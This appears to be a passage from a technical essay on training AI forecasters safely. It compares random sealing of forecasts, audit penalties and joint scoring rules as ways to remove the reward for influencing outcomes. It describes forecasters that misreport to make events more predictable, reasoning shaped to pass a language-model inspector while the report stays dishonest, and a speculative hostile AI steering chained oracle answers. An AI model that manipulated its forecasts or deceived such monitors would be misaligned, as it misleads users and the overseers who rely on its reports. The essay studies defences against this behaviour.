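*FutureWorld* uses 500 questions a day and fails to find outcomes for about 36% of them. If its developers sealed the forecasts for one question in ten and trained only on those, they would have 50 sealed forecasts and about 32 outcomes a day. Collecting 10,000 outcomes would take about 311 days, compared with 31 if they used every question.

| Share of questions sealed | Forecasts left for users each day | Outcomes for training each day | Days to collect 10,000 |
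|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 475 | 16 | 622 |
| 10% | 450 | 32 | 311 |
| 25% | 375 | 80 | 124 |
| 50% | 250 | 161 | 62 |
| 100% | 0 | 322 | 31 |

Sealing few questions also weakens the signal against misreporting. For the supplier, a report of 0 scores 0.04 worse on average than the honest report when nobody reads it, but the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.16 across outcomes. It therefore takes about 64 sealed outcomes to distinguish the average clearly from chance. Developers would need about 640 questions like the supplier's if they sealed one in ten, and about 6,400 if they sealed one in a hundred. In the second case, readers would see nearly all of the forecasts.

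Users would object most to losing the forecasts they need for decisions, such as whether a bank will fail or a supplier can repay a loan. These forecasts are also the most likely to change events, so the guarantee matters most for them. A developer will be tempted to exempt them from the draw, and if the model can recognise the exempt questions, the guarantee fails for those forecasts. Sealing extra questions that no user asked has the same weakness.

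As a compromise, developers can seal forecasts on important questions less often, but still seal some of them. If they seal 2% of the forecasts on important questions and 20% of the rest, they can give each important outcome ten times the weight of the others in training. The weighted sample then resembles the full set of questions, though a few heavily weighted outcomes make the updates noisier. Long-range questions remain a problem under any scheme, because a sealed forecast of next year's election has to stay hidden for a year, and a user who cannot see it will probably ask another forecaster.

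### Three objections to sealing

Sealing one firm's forecasts does not hide its rivals' forecasts, which can still move the outcomes its forecaster learns from, as an earlier section described. A commenter on Wei Dai's post suggests that firms share their random draws, so that they all hide their forecasts on the same questions. If three firms each independently seal a tenth of the same 500 daily questions, all three forecasts are hidden on an average of one question every two days. With a shared draw, all three are hidden on 50 questions a day. But rivals would have to agree to this, and the odds on Polymarket would still be public.

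Another objection is that a sealed forecast describes a world in which nobody reads it. In *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to put to such oracles, Armstrong concedes that the answer may therefore mean nothing real to the people who do read it. How much this matters depends on how readers react. The forecast about the supplier is still right after people read it, but a 90% chance of winning is far too high for the candidate if supporters read it and stay at home.

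Part of the solution is to decide in advance what people will do if the draw hides the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the example of forecasting whether a medical treatment will work. The forecast is useful only if doctors test the treatment when they cannot see it. *Contest* applies the same idea to choosing which research team to fund. The funders commit to picking two teams at random if the forecast stays hidden, and to comparing them after a year. They then ask the oracle which team it expects to beat the others most consistently.

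Random sealing also lets developers measure how much publishing forecasts changes outcomes. Apart from chance, sealed and published questions differ only in whether people saw the forecast. With 10,000 sealed outcomes and 90,000 published ones, developers could detect an average shift of about one percentage point in how often events happen. They should compare sealed and published questions separately for high and low forecasts, because a forecaster that makes likely events likelier and unlikely events less likely might leave the overall average unchanged.

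The most speculative objection is that a hostile party might come to control the reward. Wei Dai describes an oracle that predicts a future in which a hostile AI or an unfriendly government has taken over its training data. The best-scoring answer is then whatever that party would reward, and users may read that answer today. In the comments on *Contest*, one participant proposed asking an oracle to predict the most useful message that its users would write to themselves a week later. They also warned that people could chain such messages to see further ahead, and that a hostile AI could then send instructions back from the distant future. Another commenter noted that the AI would have to give something up in its own world to influence one in which the draw had gone the other way.

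The reply in that discussion was to pause the use of oracles after each hidden answer. If a hidden answer covers the next 30 days, nobody consults an oracle during that time, which breaks the chain. "Erasure insurance" would compensate the customers. This could work for a service that answers one question a day and hides 1% of its answers, although it would be closed about 23% of the time. A service that hid 50 forecasts a day would never reopen.

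The danger seems remote for a forecaster that only outputs probabilities, since a single number can carry very little of a hostile party's message. But a more ordinary version is plausible, in which someone who controls a website that supplies the outcomes falsifies them and so trains the forecaster to make false reports. Developers can guard against this by checking a sample of outcomes against a second source.

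### Forecasts that somebody has to read

Some forecasts are useful only if people read them in time, and developers may want to train on those too. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design rewards answers that people read, but restricts the oracle to a list of answers thought to be safe. A forecaster that outputs a single probability already comes close to meeting this restriction. But Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the worst questions for this design are those where an answer can make an unlikely event likely, as in the bank run.

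Alan Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* adds audits, which subtract an expected penalty from the forecaster's usual score. The penalty grows with the distance between the forecaster's report and the honest one. Chan proves that in both of his models of influence, drift and reversion, no strictly proper scoring rule makes honest reporting optimal, however large the penalty, unless the event's probability is exactly 0, ½ or 1. A small enough lie adds almost nothing to the penalty but still makes the event slightly more predictable, so the forecaster can raise its expected score by lying, even after the penalty.

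A larger penalty moves the best report closer to the honest forecast. In the supplier example, if the expected penalty is k times the squared distance between the report and the honest 20%, Chan's formula for the Brier score gives a best report of 0% without audits, 10% with k = 1, about 18% with k = 5 and 19.8% with k = 50.

Chan proposes to stop scoring accuracy and give the forecaster a fixed reward minus the audit penalty, like an expert on a salary who is fined for misreporting. Only the penalty then depends on the report, so an honest report earns the most. But the auditor has to know roughly what the honest forecast was, and anyone who knew that would have little need for the forecaster. Chan also counts a report as honest if it matches the probability before anyone published a forecast, so an honest forecaster would still publish the misleading 90% for the candidate. He says it is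 unclear how to impose the penalty on an algorithm. Developers could subtract it from the training reward, perhaps after a language model has inspected the forecaster's reasoning, but the forecaster might then learn to produce reasoning that passes inspection even when its report is dishonest.

Developers can do without audits if they have several outcomes for the same forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes penalising only the forecaster's error, not the unpredictability of the event. Suppose the developers publish a forecast of 20% for each of ten similar suppliers and three default. The squared gap between the default rate and the forecast is (0.30 − 0.20)² = 0.01. Chance alone would produce some gap, so the method subtracts 0.30 × 0.70 / 9, or about 0.023, which leaves an estimated error of −0.013. A true squared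 error cannot be negative, but the estimates are right on average. The forecaster would no longer gain by reporting 0. But the method needs at least two comparable outcomes, so it cannot grade a forecast of a single election.

Hudson's joint scoring rules work with one outcome but need at least two forecasters. His example is a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A single forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting 70%, which leads the hospital to withhold the extra care, and 90% of these patients die.

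Asking for separate forecasts with and without extra care doesn't solve this, because conditional forecasts can still influence the user's choice. The forecaster can claim that the risk is even higher with extra care, so that the hospital again does nothing and never tests the claim.

Hudson has two or more forecasters predict the outcome of each possible action. The user acts, and each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others:

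score of forecaster i = s(i) − average of s(j) over the other forecasters,

where s is an ordinary proper score for the action that the user took. The scores add up to zero. If an action makes the outcome easier to predict, it raises everyone's accuracy together, and the gain cancels. Comparing rollouts with their group average cancelled the gain from predictability in the same way.

In the earlier example, a user wants an outcome that has a 50% chance under one action and 25% under another, and a lone forecaster gains by claiming that the first action has only a 20% chance. In Hudson's setup, the user considers only the most favourable forecast for each action, so if a second forecaster honestly reports 50%, the user takes the first action. The liar's logarithmic score is then −0.92 and the honest forecaster's is −0.69, which leaves the liar with −0.22 after the honest forecaster's score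 is subtracted. If both had told the lie, the user would have taken the second action and both would have scored 0, but either could have gained 0.22 by switching to the truth.

Hudson proves that honest forecasts are always an equilibrium, meaning no forecaster gains by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the user takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. He also proves that only scoring rules of this zero-sum form can achieve this without building the user's preferences into the score, so developers are unlikely to get the same protection by accident.

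The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. The forecasters also have no strict incentive to be honest about actions the user doesn't take, unless the user chooses partly at random. The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes, so a forecast can still influence what the diner orders. He shows that a user can search even a very long list of actions with few comparisons.

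In Hudson's simulation with eight actions, a model trained alone became very accurate about the actions the user took, but its accuracy across all the actions fell and the user's results stopped improving. Models trained with joint scoring kept improving both their accuracy across all the actions and the user's results. Joint scoring's advantage in removing learned manipulation, described earlier, depended on the two forecasts being different. Training a model against an identical copy of itself worked only about as well as removing the reward for influence, because the updates were nearly the same. Hudson has not tested the method on real events.

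For a language model, joint scoring looks more practical than Chan's audits, because nobody has to know the honest forecast in advance and the trainer already runs several rollouts on each question. But it suits decisions with a clear list of actions, such as whether to treat a patient. Newspaper readers' combined reactions to a forecast of a bank run are much harder to describe in advance.

### Choosing between the three kinds of question

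Developers can do most of the training on resolved questions, which supply thousands of outcomes at once. They can then use a smaller number of live questions, with the forecasts sealed until the questions resolve, to correct a model that answers differently when it expects readers and to test it without leakage. Published live forecasts belong in training only if readers cannot affect the event or if the grading removes the reward for influencing it.

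| | Resolved questions | Sealed live questions | Published live questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does training reward influence on readers? | No | No, if nobody reads or acts on the forecast before the question resolves | Yes, if readers can affect the event, unless the grading cancels the gain |
| Can the outcome leak to the model? | Yes | No | No |
| Can the model tell training from use? | Often | No, if the draw is random and comes after the forecast | No, if every published forecast counts |
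| How fast do outcomes arrive? | All at once, but only from the months after the knowledge cutoff | About 32 a day, with 500 questions and one in ten sealed | About 322 a day, with 500 questions |
| What do users lose? | Nothing | The sealed forecasts, including some they need | Nothing directly, but training may make the forecasts less honest |
| When should developers use them? | For most of the training, with stored evidence and a later test period | When forecasts will have readers who can affect events | For events such as the weather, or for decisions that suit joint scoring |
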